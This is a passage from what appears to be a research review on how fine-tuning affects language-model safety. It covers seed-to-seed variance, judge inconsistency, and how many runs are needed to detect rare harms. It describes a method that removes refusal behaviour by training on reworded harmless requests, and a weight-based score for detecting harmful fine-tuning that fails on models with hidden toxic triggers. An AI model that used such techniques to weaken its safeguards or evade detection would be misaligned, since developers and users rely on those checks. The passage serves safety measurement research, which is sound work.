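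Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, examined 150 fine-tuned checkpoints. They trained two small models on two harmless general-purpose datasets, with five seeds each, and saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs (passes through the data). They gave the checkpoints 440 unsafe requests. The largest gap between seeds was for a Llama model after four epochs, which complied with 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Some of this gap is sampling noise, since each score has a standard error of up to two percentage points. But scores also varied between seeds at temperature 0, where sampling adds no noise.

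The training data mattered too. When Fraser and colleagues replaced the human-written answers in the datasets with the model's own answers to the same questions, fine-tuning did much less damage. On one dataset it even improved safety after the first epoch.

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, chose tasks with checkable answers to track skill and safety together. They fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets, with four training configurations each. Harmfulness generally rose in the first two epochs and then fell, often returning to about its original level, so extending the early trend would have predicted the wrong final result.

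Even the direction of the change depended on the test. After training on school mathematics, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model looked safer than the original on one set of unsafe requests and more dangerous on another. For the smallest model, scores from two judges often showed opposite trends. Training on multiple-choice questions led some models to answer safety questions with a single letter. One judge marked many of these answers unsafe, so part of the apparent rise in harm came from models losing the ability to answer.

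These studies measured compliance with dangerous requests, which is far more common than a one-in-a-million output. Nobody appears to have measured how much the rate of a rare harm varies between seeds, but we can calculate how such variation would limit a conclusion. If the true change varies between runs with standard deviation τ, and each run's change is estimated with standard error s, the average over m runs has a standard error of

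$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2+s^2}{m}}.$$

Suppose a type of training raises harm by 0.2 per 100,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 between runs. Detecting the average rise with the usual 80% power takes about 18 runs, even if the developer measures each run perfectly. If each measurement has a standard error of 0.1, it takes about 20. A doubly robust estimator can reduce that standard error but not the variation between runs.

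τ is irrelevant to deciding whether to release a particular model, because users will receive only that model. But a developer choosing between datasets or testing a safety method needs to know what usually happens across training runs, and a single run can easily mislead. Schreiber and Goldstein tried two seeds on each of 12 open models. Two of the models became significantly misaligned with both seeds, and another three with only one.

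### Direction and persistence

Some of the variation between kinds of training comes from what the examples teach the model to do differently. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) made models less safe using only harmless requests and answers. They reworded ordinary requests so that the models tended to refuse them, then trained the models to give the original helpful answers. The models learned to refuse less often in general, including when requests were harmful.

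The effect depended on whether the model could learn a narrower rule. When Wang and colleagues added four alarming keywords to the end of each request, the model initially refused 94% of the requests, and after training it failed to refuse only 5% of harmful requests. When they scattered the same keywords through each request, the model initially refused 91%, but after training it failed to refuse 69% of harmful requests. They suggest that the model can easily learn to ignore keywords in a fixed place without changing how it refuses in general.

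In longer runs on a smaller model, harmful compliance rose early and mostly fell back by step 300 when the keywords were at the end, but it stayed high up to step 1,000 when the requests were fully reworded. The failure rate was also far from linear in the share of such data in the training set. Raising that share from 10% to 50% increased the failure rate from 11% to 15%, while raising it from 50% to 100% increased the failure rate to 94%.

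The weights may change more steadily than the behaviour. In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained reference models to comply with harmful requests, to refuse them, or to do harmless tasks. They then scored other weight updates by their similarity to the harmful references. Across 760 checkpoints from four models, the rank correlations between this score and the share of harmful examples in the training data were 0.986 to 0.992. Training on the same harmful prompts paired with refusals gave much lower scores, so the score reflects how the model learned to respond to those prompts.

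In a separate test of 300 checkpoints, the score's rank correlation with the success rate of attacks was between 0.72 and 0.93, depending on the model. The score has no fixed relation to a probability of harm, so it can't replace an estimate of p′ − p. A developer could compute it for every checkpoint without generating any text, and run the compute-intensive comparison for those where the score rises. The score only works for the kinds of harm in the references. On models with hidden triggers for toxic answers, the original score did worse than chance at separating the altered models from the rest. Adding examples of such models to the references improved it, but it still made many mistakes.
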